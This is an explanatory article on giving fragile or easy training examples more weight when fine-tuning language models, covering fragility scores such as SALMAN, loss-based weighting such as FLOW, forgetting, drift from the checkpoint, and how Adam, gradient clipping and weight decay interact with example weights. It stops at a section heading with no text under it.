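# Giving fragile training examples more weight in fine-tuning: effects on generalisation and on drift from the pretrained model

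## What does it mean to give fragile examples more weight?

Example weighting makes some training examples count for more than others when training a machine-learning model. In fine-tuning, developers take a general-purpose language model and train it further for a particular job. The weights then affect both how well the model learns the job and how much training changes the original model. One proposal is to give more weight to fragile examples, meaning those where a small change to the input, such as a typo or a swapped word, greatly changes the model's internal representation of the text or its prediction.

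### From checkpoint to fine-tuned model

A language model is a large mathematical function that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters over an enormous body of text until the model predicts the next token well. The saved parameters are called the pretrained checkpoint. Producing one is expensive, so people who want a specialised model often download somebody else's and train it further.

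Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a common way to carry on. The developer collects inputs with known correct outputs, such as questions with answers or reviews with labels, and trains the model to make those outputs more probable. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) writes out the standard objective: for each example, take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct output, then add these up. The quantity for a single example is its loss, ℓ_i(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters together. If the model gives the correct output a probability of 1, the loss on that example is zero. At a probability of one half it is 0.69, and at one in a hundred it is 4.6. Dividing the sum by the number of examples, n, gives the ordinary average loss:

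L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ_i(θ)

Training lowers this number in small steps, each usually based on a small batch of examples. Each step computes the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

### What a weight does

Weighted fine-tuning multiplies each example's loss by a number of its own, the example weight w_i:

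L(θ) = Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ)

If every w_i equals 1/n, this is the ordinary average. Each example's gradient is multiplied by its weight, so an example with weight 2 contributes as much as two copies with weight 1, and a weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting the example. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect where the minimum lies, so doubling all of them just doubles the size of each step in plain gradient descent.

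Suppose a model has to label three film reviews as positive or negative. The numbers below are invented, but the calculation is the one used for a real two-label task. Training on an example pushes up the model's score for the correct label with a strength of w × (1 − p), where w is the example's weight and p is the probability the model currently gives to that label.

| Review | p | Loss | Fragile? | Push, equal weights | Push, more weight on fragile | Push, more weight on easy |
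|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish" (positive) | 0.9 | 0.11 | no | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 |
| "Not half bad" (positive) | 0.8 | 0.22 | yes | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.40 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 |
| "I laughed, which the director cannot have wanted" (negative) | 0.2 | 1.61 | no | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |

With equal weights, the third review supplies 73% of the total push because the model gets it wrong. Doubling the weight of the fragile review, "Not half bad", and halving the others brings it level with the third review, at 47% each. Favouring the easy reviews instead raises the share of "A joy from start to finish" from 9% to 20%.

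The table also separates fragility from difficulty, which are easy to confuse. An example is hard if a specified model has high loss on it. "Not half bad" is easy but still fragile, because in this made-up case one typo would change the model's prediction. The model gets the sarcastic review wrong however it is spelled, so that example is hard but robust.

### Five outcomes with overlapping names

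Whether a set of example weights is good depends on what one measures after fine-tuning. There are at least five possible measures, and papers use their names loosely.

The simplest test measures in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 40,000 English meal descriptions to estimate carbohydrate, fat, protein and energy. On English descriptions held back from training, the average error fell from 35.3 to 16.4.

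Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same kind of score on test data from a different source. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a card game in which the model must combine four cards into an equation that makes 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the OOD test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. As supervised fine-tuning went on, the success rate of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B under the new rule fell from 11.5% to 3.4% in the text version of the game. That rate was low to begin with, but in a navigation task whose OOD test replaced compass directions with left and right, accuracy per step fell from 80.8% to 1.3%.

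How much OOD accuracy falls depends heavily on the test. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B to detect hallucinations (false or unsupported statements in a model's output) improved their results on OOD Chinese texts but worsened them on OOD English texts and agent tasks. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), which disputes the view that SFT cannot generalise, tests more variants of the card game. Some change the rule, so that face cards count as 5, 7 or 12. Others make the game harder by using five cards in a hand or cards from 14 to 19. All of these variants are OOD, but a model that handles a new rule may well fail on a bigger hand.

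Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause errors. The alteration can be small, because the attacker can search for one that works. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), a Llama 3.2 model solved 40.67% of the ordinary questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, but only 25.33% when a five-token adversarial prefix was added to each question. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) turned olympiad problems into templates with changeable numbers and found variants that systematically misled stronger models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini-Pro. They describe these variants as both adversarial and distribution shifts, so OOD accuracy and adversarial robustness are nearly the same in their competition. The two are separate in general, because text from an unfamiliar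 source may be strange to the model without anyone having chosen it to cause errors.

### Forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the checkpoint had. Detecting it requires running the same test before and after fine-tuning, on an ability the fine-tuning was not meant to change.

Tang and colleagues compared eight published maths models with the models their developers had started from, which were all Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used MathIF, a test of 420 maths questions with requirements on the form of the answer, such as a ban on capital letters. On average, maths correctness rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, while a hard instruction-following score fell from 50.1% to 21.3%.

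Both can happen on a single question. The models had to find the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by x² − 1, and answer in lower-case letters only. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct kept to lower case but made an arithmetic error and answered −8x + 3. OpenThinker2-32B, a fine-tuned version of it, gave the correct answer, −13x + 3, but used ordinary capitals, including a capital R for the remainder.

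For a user who needs both skills, the gain in maths does not always make up for the loss. The fine-tuned model s1.1-32B gave a correct answer in the required form 17.6% of the time, against 31.9% for its parent. In the smallest pair, the rate rose from 3.6% for the parent to 6.7% for the fine-tuned model, presumably because the parent got so little of the maths right that the rate could not fall much.

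The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests, so "pretrained" here refers to the models as downloaded rather than models trained only on next-token prediction. Qwen2.5 is no longer a recent family, but the nutrition experiment covers the newer Qwen3 and Gemma 4, and the forgetting there is worse. The prompt told the models to flag any input that had nothing to do with food. Qwen3-8B did so 99.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 10.7% afterwards. Tang and colleagues detected failures by searching for stock phrases such as "contributes about", a rough check that is nonetheless unlikely to have produced a gap of that size.

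A lower score does not show whether a model has lost the ability or still has it but is overriding it with another habit. Most of the maths and coding models in the study were trained on long written-out reasoning, and they may have picked up a habit of answering in that one style despite the user's instructions.

The usual tests can also miss forgetting. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model further on legal data. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 0.4%, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the continued training of open-weight models, reports that forgetting in large models tends to be a slow erosion of particular capabilities and rarely a sudden collapse. Forgetting in the nutrition models looks much more like a collapse, at least after ten passes over one narrow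 dataset.

The terms are least settled here. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) fine-tunes models on conversations and reports an "OOD score", their average accuracy on six general benchmarks of science questions and everyday reasoning. Many researchers would call a fall in that score forgetting. Thede and colleagues define forgetting as systematic, harmful drift from the base model.

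### Drift

The term "drift" is more useful when it refers only to how far the fine-tuned model has moved from its checkpoint, in its parameters, internal representations or outputs. Forgetting is then a change in performance that may or may not accompany drift.

In *SALMAN*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in the ordinary way on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They compared its representations with those of the pretrained checkpoint using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of representations arrange the same inputs. The score was 0.9963 at layer 1, where almost nothing had changed, 0.9166 at layer 11, and 0.1459 at layer 12, the last layer.

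The same fine-tuned model reached 92.31% accuracy on validation data, examples kept out of training to check the model. A model can therefore have good in-distribution accuracy even when its last layer barely resembles the original. Such a large change may even be expected, since the last layer is closest to the new task's output. Finding out whether GPT-2 lost any of its earlier abilities would require testing them directly, because the CKA score doesn't measure them.

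### Two claims that look opposed

Cheng and colleagues give fragile training examples more weight in fine-tuning. They score each example's fragility by comparing distances between examples at the model's first and last layers. They report that accuracy holds steady or improves and that the fine-tuned model's representations end up closer to those of the pretrained checkpoint.

*Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues, 2025) describes FLOW, a method that ranks examples by their loss under the pretrained checkpoint and gives the easy, low-loss ones more weight. The researchers argue that easy examples limit drift, and in their experiments FLOW led to less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning.

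Fragility and loss are different measurements, and an example can score low on one and high on the other. The two teams' recommendations therefore need not conflict, although one team can seem to favour difficult examples and the other easy ones. Cheng and colleagues encourage that reading by describing robust data as easy and fragile data as harder. "Not half bad" is the most fragile of the three film reviews but has low loss, so a FLOW-style weighting would not suppress it. The sarcastic review is robust but has high loss, and both schemes in the table halve its weight.

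Whether the two methods conflict on real data depends on how often the fragile examples are also the high-loss ones. If the overlap is small, both findings can hold. If it is large, the methods assign nearly opposite weights, and the agreement in their results needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that Cheng and colleagues compared representations, while Sanyal and colleagues mainly tested how much accuracy the model kept on other tasks.

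## Which training examples count as fragile?

Whether fragile examples are mostly the high-loss ones depends partly on how researchers measure fragility. The obvious method is to edit an example and record how the model's response changes. But the result depends on the choice of edits, and trying many edits on every example in a large training set is slow. The SALMAN score, which Cheng and colleagues use to set their weights, uses the other examples in the dataset in place of edited versions. If two reviews have similar representations at the model's first layer and very different ones at its last, a small change in the wording of reviews like these can probably change the model's response a lot.

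### How the SALMAN score works

The calculation starts by turning each example into two vectors, or lists of numbers, one at the model's first layer and one at its last. The models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for every token and update it at each layer through attention, a mechanism that mixes information between tokens. Attention runs in several parallel copies called heads. To get a single vector for the example at each of the two layers, Cheng and colleagues average the attention outputs over the heads, then take a weighted average over the tokens, with weights computed from the outputs themselves.

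Pooling makes the vectors steadier. Cheng and colleagues ran BERT, a small language model from 2018, several times on the same inputs from a question-answering dataset without fixing the random seed. The token vectors from different runs had a cosine similarity of only 0.23, while the pooled vectors scored 1.00. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, and 1 means that they point the same way.)

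The next step is to build a graph for each layer. Every example is a point, and edges join it to its k nearest neighbours, with k between 10 and 70 in the experiments. Cheng and colleagues measure distances within a graph by effective resistance, which treats every edge as a resistor. The effective resistance between two points is the voltage between them when one amp of current flows in at one and out at the other.

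With one-ohm resistors, three points in a line have a resistance of 1 + 1 = 2 ohms from end to end. Opposite corners of a square are also two edges apart, but the current can take either of two 2-ohm routes, so the resistance is 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1 ohm. Extra routes therefore bring points closer together by lowering the resistance between them. In the real graphs, an edge's resistance is the squared distance between the two examples' vectors. Two reviews in a dense cluster are close, while two reviews in parts of the graph joined by only a few edges are far apart.

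Cheng and colleagues also use effective resistance to thin out the graph (sparsification). For each edge, they divide the effective resistance between its ends by the resistance of the edge alone. This ratio is 1 in the line, where there is no other route, and 0.75 in the square, where some of the current goes round the other three sides. They delete edges with a low ratio because these are nearly redundant. On Cora, a standard test graph, the distances after deleting about 20% of the edges had a correlation of 0.90 with the original distances.

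Each pair of neighbouring examples p and q now has a distance at the first layer and a distance at the last. Their ratio is

γ(p, q) = last-layer distance / first-layer distance

and the SALMAN score of p is the average, over its neighbours q, of

γ(p, q)³ + γ(p, q)⁻³

If the distance stays the same, γ = 1 and the pair contributes 1 + 1 = 2, the lowest possible value. If the distance doubles, γ = 2 and the pair contributes 8 + 0.125 = 8.125. If it halves, γ = 0.5 and the pair contributes 0.125 + 8, also 8.125. Stretching and collapsing therefore count equally. Because γ is cubed, a single extreme neighbour can outweigh many moderate ones. An example with nine neighbours at γ = 1 and one at γ = 3 scores about 4.5, while an example with all ten neighbours at γ = 1.5 scores about 3.7.

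The relative scale of the two layers matters too. If every last-layer distance were twice as large, an example with all its neighbours at γ = 0.5 would drop from 8.125 to 2, and one with all its neighbours at γ = 1 would rise from 2 to 8.125.

The score uses neither the example's label nor the model's prediction, so a positive review mislabelled as negative gets the same score as it would with the right label. Scoring is also fairly quick, taking about 11 minutes for the roughly 67,000 examples in SST-2, a film-review dataset.

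It is debatable whether collapse, where different inputs end up with similar representations, should count as fragility. Collapse ought to make the output change less after a small edit, and a good sentiment model needs some of it, since thousands of differently worded reviews all mean "positive". But it may also make the model ignore a change that matters. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes invariance adversarial examples, where an alteration changes the true label but not the model's answer, from sensitivity adversarial examples, where a small alteration changes the model's answer when it should not.

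Cheng and colleagues tested whether counting collapse improves the ranking, using GPT-2 on RTE, a set of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. Including collapse lowered the similarity between original and edited texts from 0.9755 to 0.9662 in the fragile group and raised it from 0.9844 to 0.9917 in the robust group, so the ranking separated the two groups better. For BERT and LLaMA-7B on SST-2, including collapse barely changed the similarities.

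### Testing the score against real edits

The main test of the SALMAN score compares the 1% of examples with the highest scores to the 1% with the lowest. Cheng and colleagues edited both groups by the same amount, using deletions, insertions and swaps, and measured the cosine similarity between each example's output representations before and after. For BERT on SST-2, the similarity was 0.9911 in the robust group and 0.8711 in the fragile group. The fragile group had lower similarity for all six models on both datasets, but the gap varied widely, from 0.168 for ALBERT on SST-2 to 0.007 for RoBERTa on MNLI, a larger collection of sentence pairs.

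For GPT-2 on SST-2, the case reported in most detail, the fragile and robust groups differ more sharply in how far the edits shifted the model's output probabilities. This shift, measured by KL divergence, was 0.19 in the fragile group and less than one millionth in the robust group.

Two simpler rankings served as baselines. The Euclidean ranking uses the size of an example's embedding, and the Jacobian ranking uses how steeply the model's output changes as the input changes. The table gives the cosine similarities for GPT-2 after edits made with spaCy, a text-processing library.

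| Ranking | SST-2, robust group | SST-2, fragile group | MNLI, robust group | MNLI, fragile group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMAN | 0.9981 | 0.9772 | 0.9995 | 0.9730 |
| Euclidean | 0.9953 | 0.9986 | 0.9918 | 0.9898 |
| Jacobian | 0.9964 | 0.9965 | 0.9942 | 0.9793 |

Cheng and colleagues report absolute gaps on SST-2 of 0.0209 for SALMAN, 0.0033 for the Euclidean ranking and 0.0001 for the Jacobian ranking. In both baseline rankings, the supposedly robust examples moved slightly more than the supposedly fragile ones, which makes SALMAN look better on SST-2 than the absolute gaps suggest. On MNLI, however, the Jacobian ranking did work, with a gap of 0.0149 against SALMAN's 0.0265.

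This is decent evidence that the two ends of the SALMAN ranking differ in the intended way, but little evidence about the middle 98% of examples, which a weighting scheme also has to put in order. The choice of k, the number of neighbours, is another concern. For GPT-2 on MNLI, Cheng and colleagues used 50 neighbours for the simple edits, 70 for the spaCy edits and 20 for edits from TextAttack, a library of adversarial attacks. Because the score is computed without edits, k shouldn't have to change with the kind of edit, and if they chose it by looking at the results, the reported gaps are somewhat inflated. However, when they tried 15, 20 and 30 neighbours for GPT-2 on SST-2, the fragile group's KL divergence ranged from 0.10 to 0.19 and was always far above the robust group's.

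### Rankings that use the label

Most other ways of ranking training examples depend on whether the model gets the label right. The simplest is to rank them by loss, but the ranking depends on when one measures the loss. FLOW uses the loss under the pretrained checkpoint, while other methods average the loss over all of training.

The classification margin is closely related. It is the model's raw score for the correct label, β_correct, minus its highest raw score for any other label:

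m = β_correct − max β_other

A positive margin means the model is right. With two labels, the loss at margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), so at any given moment, ranking examples by loss reverses their ranking by margin. Of the three invented reviews from earlier, "A joy from start to finish" has a margin of 2.2, "Not half bad" has 1.4, and the sarcastic one has −1.4.

One can also count how often the model changes its mind. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, define a forgetting event as a change from a right answer to a wrong one on the same training example. They checked the model's answer each time the example came up in a batch. A run of right, wrong, right, right, wrong contains two forgetting events. An example is unforgettable if the model learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again. Examples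 that the model never learns go to the top of the ranking, as if it had forgotten them infinitely often. (This kind of forgetting happens within one task and has no direct connection with losing the checkpoint's abilities.)

In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training examples were unforgettable in all five runs, compared with 31.3% in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Examples that were forgotten more often also tended to be more badly misclassified when they were forgotten. The rank correlation between an example's number of forgetting events and its average margin at those events was −0.74.

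Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use the probability of the correct label instead of a count of right and wrong answers. Let p_e be that probability after epoch e, where an epoch is one pass through the training data, and let E be the number of epochs. They calculate

confidence: μ = (1/E) Σ p_e

variability: σ = √[(1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)²]

and plot every example by these two numbers to make a data map. High confidence with low variability makes an example "easy-to-learn", and low confidence with low variability makes it "hard-to-learn". High variability makes it "ambiguous". Probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 over five epochs, for instance, give a confidence of 0.56 and a variability of 0.27, which is ambiguous. Probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.10 give 0.09 and 0.02, which is hard-to-learn.

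An example can be ambiguous in this sense without being fragile, because variability measures how the model's output on the same input changes over training, while fragility concerns how a fixed model's output changes when the input is altered.

Zheng, Xi and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness*, adapted the data map to fragility. At each epoch they look for the small change to an example's word embeddings, the vectors that represent its words, that raises the loss most:

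ℓ_adv(x) = max ℓ(x′), over all x′ within a distance ε of x

The search takes eight steps, each in a direction that increases the loss, and in practice the limit ε was not enforced. An example's sensitivity is the average of ℓ_adv over the epochs, and its variability is the standard deviation. The flip rate is the share of epochs in which the model gets the altered version wrong. With BERT on SST-2, most examples were non-robust by this measure, a smaller group was robust, and "swing" examples alternated between the two.

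This measure partly overlaps with difficulty because the search includes the unaltered example, so the loss under attack can never be lower than the ordinary loss. Suppose an attack on the sarcastic review lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.20 to 0.15, and an attack on "Not half bad" lowers it from 0.80 to 0.20. The sarcastic review has the higher loss under attack, 1.90 against 1.61, although the attack hardly affected it. Subtracting the ordinary loss would rank them more sensibly, with an increase of 0.29 for the sarcastic review and 1.39 for "Not half bad".

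### Four difficult cases

The rankings differ most clearly on examples that are unusual in different ways. The entries below are predictions based on the definitions, and experiments support some of these predictions. A decision boundary separates the inputs that a model gives one label from those it gives another.

| Example | Loss and margin | Forgetting events | Data map | Loss under attack | SALMAN score |
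|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | high loss, negative margin | many | hard-to-learn | high | same as with the right label |
| Rare but correct | high loss until learned | often several | hard-to-learn or ambiguous | high until learned | high or low |
| Ambiguous to a reader | medium loss, margin near zero | often several | ambiguous or hard-to-learn | high | high or low |
| Easy, near a decision boundary | low loss, positive margin | few or none | easy-to-learn | high | high if a close neighbour lies across the boundary |

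Mislabelled examples are common enough to matter. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) reports that in SST-2 "Lacks depth" is marked as positive and "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" as negative. Difficulty rankings pick out such examples. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, none of the affected images was unforgettable.

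Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that need common sense. They chose examples that had been easy to learn, and the model's confidence on them fell after retraining. They then used confidence to search for errors in the original data. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 suspected errors and 50 other examples without seeing the original labels. Of the suspected errors, 67% were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, against 13% of the others. For SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%.

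Giving more weight to hard examples can therefore increase the weight on mislabelled ones. Rankings based on attacks have the same problem. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), most of the images that were hardest under attack looked ambiguous or even mislabelled. The SALMAN score does not specifically select mislabelled examples, but it does not filter them out either. If "Lacks depth" were fragile, a SALMAN-based scheme would give it a large weight despite its wrong label.

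A rare but correct example can look like a mislabelled one, because the model has high loss on both early in training. Maini and colleagues separate them by training a model on half the data until it gets every example right, then training it on the other half and recording when it starts getting each of the original examples permanently wrong. The model forgot mislabelled examples quickly, forgot rare ones more slowly, and still got complex examples right, meaning those that need a more elaborate rule or more data to learn. With 10% wrong labels in CIFAR-10, this timing ranked a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a random correct one 94% of the time. Measures taken only during training on the first half did so between 58% and 90% of the time.

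Rarity affects the SALMAN score in another way. A rare example has no close neighbours, so the graph joins it to distant ones. For example, if the last layer places a rave review written in obscure slang among ordinary raves, the distances shrink and γ falls below 1. The review may then score as fragile even though the model represents its meaning correctly.

The "ambiguous" region of a data map differs slightly from ambiguity to a human reader. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared the map with human disagreement, using SNLI examples that several people had labelled. People disagreed more on examples with low confidence, and once confidence was known, variability added little information. An example that divides human readers may therefore fall in the map's hard-to-learn region rather than its ambiguous one. Zheng and colleagues list "bittersweet", which SST-2 marks as positive, among their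 swing examples. If a model gives both labels about the same probability, a tiny edit can flip its prediction while barely changing its representation of the text. The example would then count as fragile in a test of predictions, but might not in a test of representations.

An example's distance to the decision boundary is roughly its margin divided by the rate at which edits reduce that margin. Loss measures only the margin, so it doesn't capture how fragile "Not half bad" is. That example has a margin of 1.4, so if a typo lowers the margin by 3, the prediction flips. "A joy from start to finish" has a margin of 2.2, and if its worst single typo lowers the margin by only 0.5, it would take about five typos of that size to flip the prediction.

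The SALMAN score can detect such an example if the dataset has suitable neighbours. "Half bad" might be close to "Not half bad" at the first layer and far from it at the last, which would give a large γ. But the model should separate those two phrases, because they mean opposite things. The formula doesn't use labels, so the score doesn't distinguish a model that is rightly sensitive to "not" from one that is wrongly sensitive to a typo. Some of the examples it ranks as fragile may therefore be ones where a small change of wording changes the meaning.

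### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), uses "non-robust" to describe features rather than examples. A feature is a pattern in the input that helps to predict the label. It is non-robust if it predicts well on ordinary data but a small change to the input can make it misleading. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of the paper, adversarial examples can arise when an attacker manipulates features that are highly predictive but fragile.

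Suppose positive reviews contain more exclamation marks than negative ones. The pattern may hold for new reviews from the same website, so a model gains accuracy by using it, but an attacker can add or remove an exclamation mark without changing what a review means. "A joy from start to finish!" contains this non-robust feature and a more robust one, the word "joy". The review itself may be robust, because the model would classify it correctly from "joy" alone. Raising its weight strengthens the training signal for both features. Non-robust features can therefore occur outside the fragile examples, and weighting whole examples gives only coarse control over which features a model learns.

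Robust features can also cause problems. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* links excessive sensitivity with non-robust features that generalise, and excessive invariance with robust features that predict the labels of a standard dataset but not those of the wider task. MNIST contained such "overly-robust" features in the paper's experiments.

### How far the rankings agree

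At least for images, different difficulty scores give fairly similar rankings. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 40 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10 and ranked the training images by loss, accuracy, margin, forgetting events and several other scores. The rank correlations between the averaged scores were all above 0.6. A single common factor accounted for about 85% of the variation, so for many purposes one score can replace another.

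The rankings are noisy for individual examples. Kwok and colleagues split the images into an easier and a harder half using scores averaged over five runs. When they repeated the split with five other runs, between 5% and 20% of the images moved to the other half. They also say it is unclear how the variability measure from dataset cartography fits in.

They left out scores based on adversarial attacks, which come closest to measuring fragility. But they cite Baldock and colleagues (2021), who found that a difficulty score called prediction depth correlated well with adversarial margins, so hard images and fragile images seem to overlap somewhat.

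For text, the evidence is more indirect. Zheng and colleagues found that BERT learned robust examples faster than non-robust ones, which suggests that robust examples tend to be easy. Some of this link is inevitable because their measure of robustness includes the ordinary loss. But ranking examples by robustness is not interchangeable with ranking them by ordinary loss. BERT kept 23.9% accuracy under attack when trained on the most robust half of SST-2, against 12.7% when trained on a half chosen in the same way from ordinary losses. The results should have been much closer if the two halves had contained nearly the same examples.

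Cheng and colleagues did not compare the SALMAN ranking with loss, forgetting events or cartography, so they are assuming that robust examples are easy. The definitions give no strong reason to expect a close match, since loss depends on the label and the SALMAN score does not. Checking would take little compute, because one can get both the SALMAN score and the loss that FLOW uses by running the pretrained checkpoint over the training set, before any fine-tuning.

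## How do example weights change what a model learns?

Training multiplies each example's gradient by its weight, whichever ranking the weights come from. If the model cannot fit all its training examples at once, the weights determine how it trades off errors on some examples against errors on others. A large network can often fit them all, and then the weights mostly affect which examples it learns first.

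### A model with one parameter

Take a model with a single parameter θ, which is 0 at the checkpoint. The training data contain two groups of examples. The near group has its lowest loss at θ = 1 and the far group at θ = 3:

ℓ_near = ½(θ − 1)²

ℓ_far = ½(θ − 3)²

The two curves bend equally sharply, so they have the same curvature. With weights w_near and w_far that add up to 1, training ends where the weighted gradients cancel:

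w_near(θ − 1) + w_far(θ − 3) = 0, so θ = w_near + 3w_far

Training with equal weights ends at θ = 2. Training with a weight of 0.75 on the far group ends at 2.5, and with the same weight on the near group it ends at 1.5. The checkpoint is at θ = 0, so these values also measure the drift. Drift therefore grows with the weight on examples that the model can fit only by moving far from the checkpoint.

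Here the loss under the checkpoint identifies those examples, because it is 0.5 for the near group and 4.5 for the far group. FLOW builds on this intuition, which Sanyal and colleagues support with a theory of linear models. Fragility is a less reliable guide, because extra weight on fragile examples reduces drift if most of them have low loss, like "Not half bad", and increases it if most have high loss.

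The curvature of each group's loss also affects where θ ends up. If the far group's loss had three times the curvature, equal weights would put θ at (1 + 3 × 3)/(1 + 3) = 2.5, the same value as if the far group had three times the weight. Pulls in opposite directions can also cancel. With optima at −1 and 3, a weight of 0.75 on the first group leaves θ at 0, so the model doesn't drift even though neither group's optimum is at the checkpoint. Examples can pull a real model's billions of parameters in many directions, so the loss under the checkpoint is only a rough guide to how much drift an example causes.

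### How much data the weights use

Suppose the weights run evenly from 0 to 1 across the training set, as in the linear scheme that Cheng and colleagues use. The top quarter of the examples then holds 44% of the total weight and the bottom quarter 6%. This uneven use of the data makes the result noisier, as if the training set were smaller. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

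For n examples with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean weight is 1/2 and the mean squared weight is 1/3, so the effective sample size is (n/2)² / (n/3) = 3n/4. If the noise in the examples is unrelated to their weights, a weighted average over 40,000 examples is as noisy as an ordinary average over 30,000. Its standard error is about 15% larger than that of an ordinary average over all 40,000.

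That is a modest drawback, but more extreme weights make it worse. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) describes low effective sample size and high variance as a general problem of an earlier family of reweighting methods. It addresses this by learning several sets of weights from different random starts and averaging them.

### Smaller losses and smaller steps

A mean weight of 1/2 also halves the average loss, and roughly halves the gradient if the heavily weighted examples do not have unusually large gradients. In plain gradient descent, each step is the learning rate times the gradient, so halving the gradient has the same effect as halving the learning rate.

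In a short run, scaling down the whole loss can reduce drift by itself. Take the one-parameter model with equal weights, and define training time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At time 1, θ is 2(1 − e⁻¹) = 1.26 with the original loss and 2(1 − e^(−0.5)) = 0.79 with the loss halved. Drift is 38% lower even though neither group gained weight relative to the other. Dividing all the weights by their mean removes this effect.

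Most people fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which are much less sensitive to the scale of the loss. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and takes the step

Δ = −α × m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ by default. As Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, point out, multiplying every gradient by c multiplies m by c and √v by c as well, so c cancels if ε is negligible. Halving the loss therefore leaves the steps almost unchanged. The cancellation applies only to a factor that stays constant. If one batch happens to contain heavily weighted examples, its gradient still counts for more in the running averages.

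Adam also limits how far each parameter can move during fine-tuning, whatever the example weights. In ordinary conditions, each step changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate, α, so 1,000 steps at α = 10⁻⁵ change it by at most about 0.01.

Gradient clipping can cancel the effect of halving the loss, even in plain gradient descent. If the length of the whole gradient exceeds a threshold, commonly 1, the training program shrinks the gradient to that length. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) describes some form of clipping as universal in language modelling. Gradients of length 3 and 1.5 both shrink to 1, so halving the first makes no difference to the update. A gradient of length 0.8 is below the threshold, so halving it has the usual effect.

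How often clipping happens varies widely between training runs. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) covers 32 pretraining runs of tiny bilingual models. After warm-up, the gradient was longer than the clipping threshold of 1 on 98.7% to 99.99% of steps, with typical lengths of 2.6 to 3.6. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), another pretraining run with the same threshold, clipping occurred on only 0.16% of steps.

Constant clipping also weakens the example weights, because it shrinks every batch gradient to the same length. A batch of heavily weighted examples then moves the model no further than any other batch, and the weights only change how much each example contributes relative to the others in its batch. With one example per batch, the weights would have no effect.

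Weight decay slightly shrinks the model's parameters, not the example weights, at every step. One version adds a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the loss. Halving the example losses without halving the penalty doubles the penalty's relative strength. With λ = 0.1 and equal example weights, the one-parameter model ends at 1.82 with the full loss and at 1.67 with half of it. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW, which applies the decay separately from Adam's rescaled gradient. Under AdamW, halving the loss barely changes either the decay or the rescaled gradient.

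Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, which is the checkpoint in the toy model but not in a real one. Decay therefore pulls a real model away from its checkpoint, though only slightly in a short run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, decay of that strength shrinks the parameters by about 0.1% over 1,000 steps.

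### When the model can fit every example

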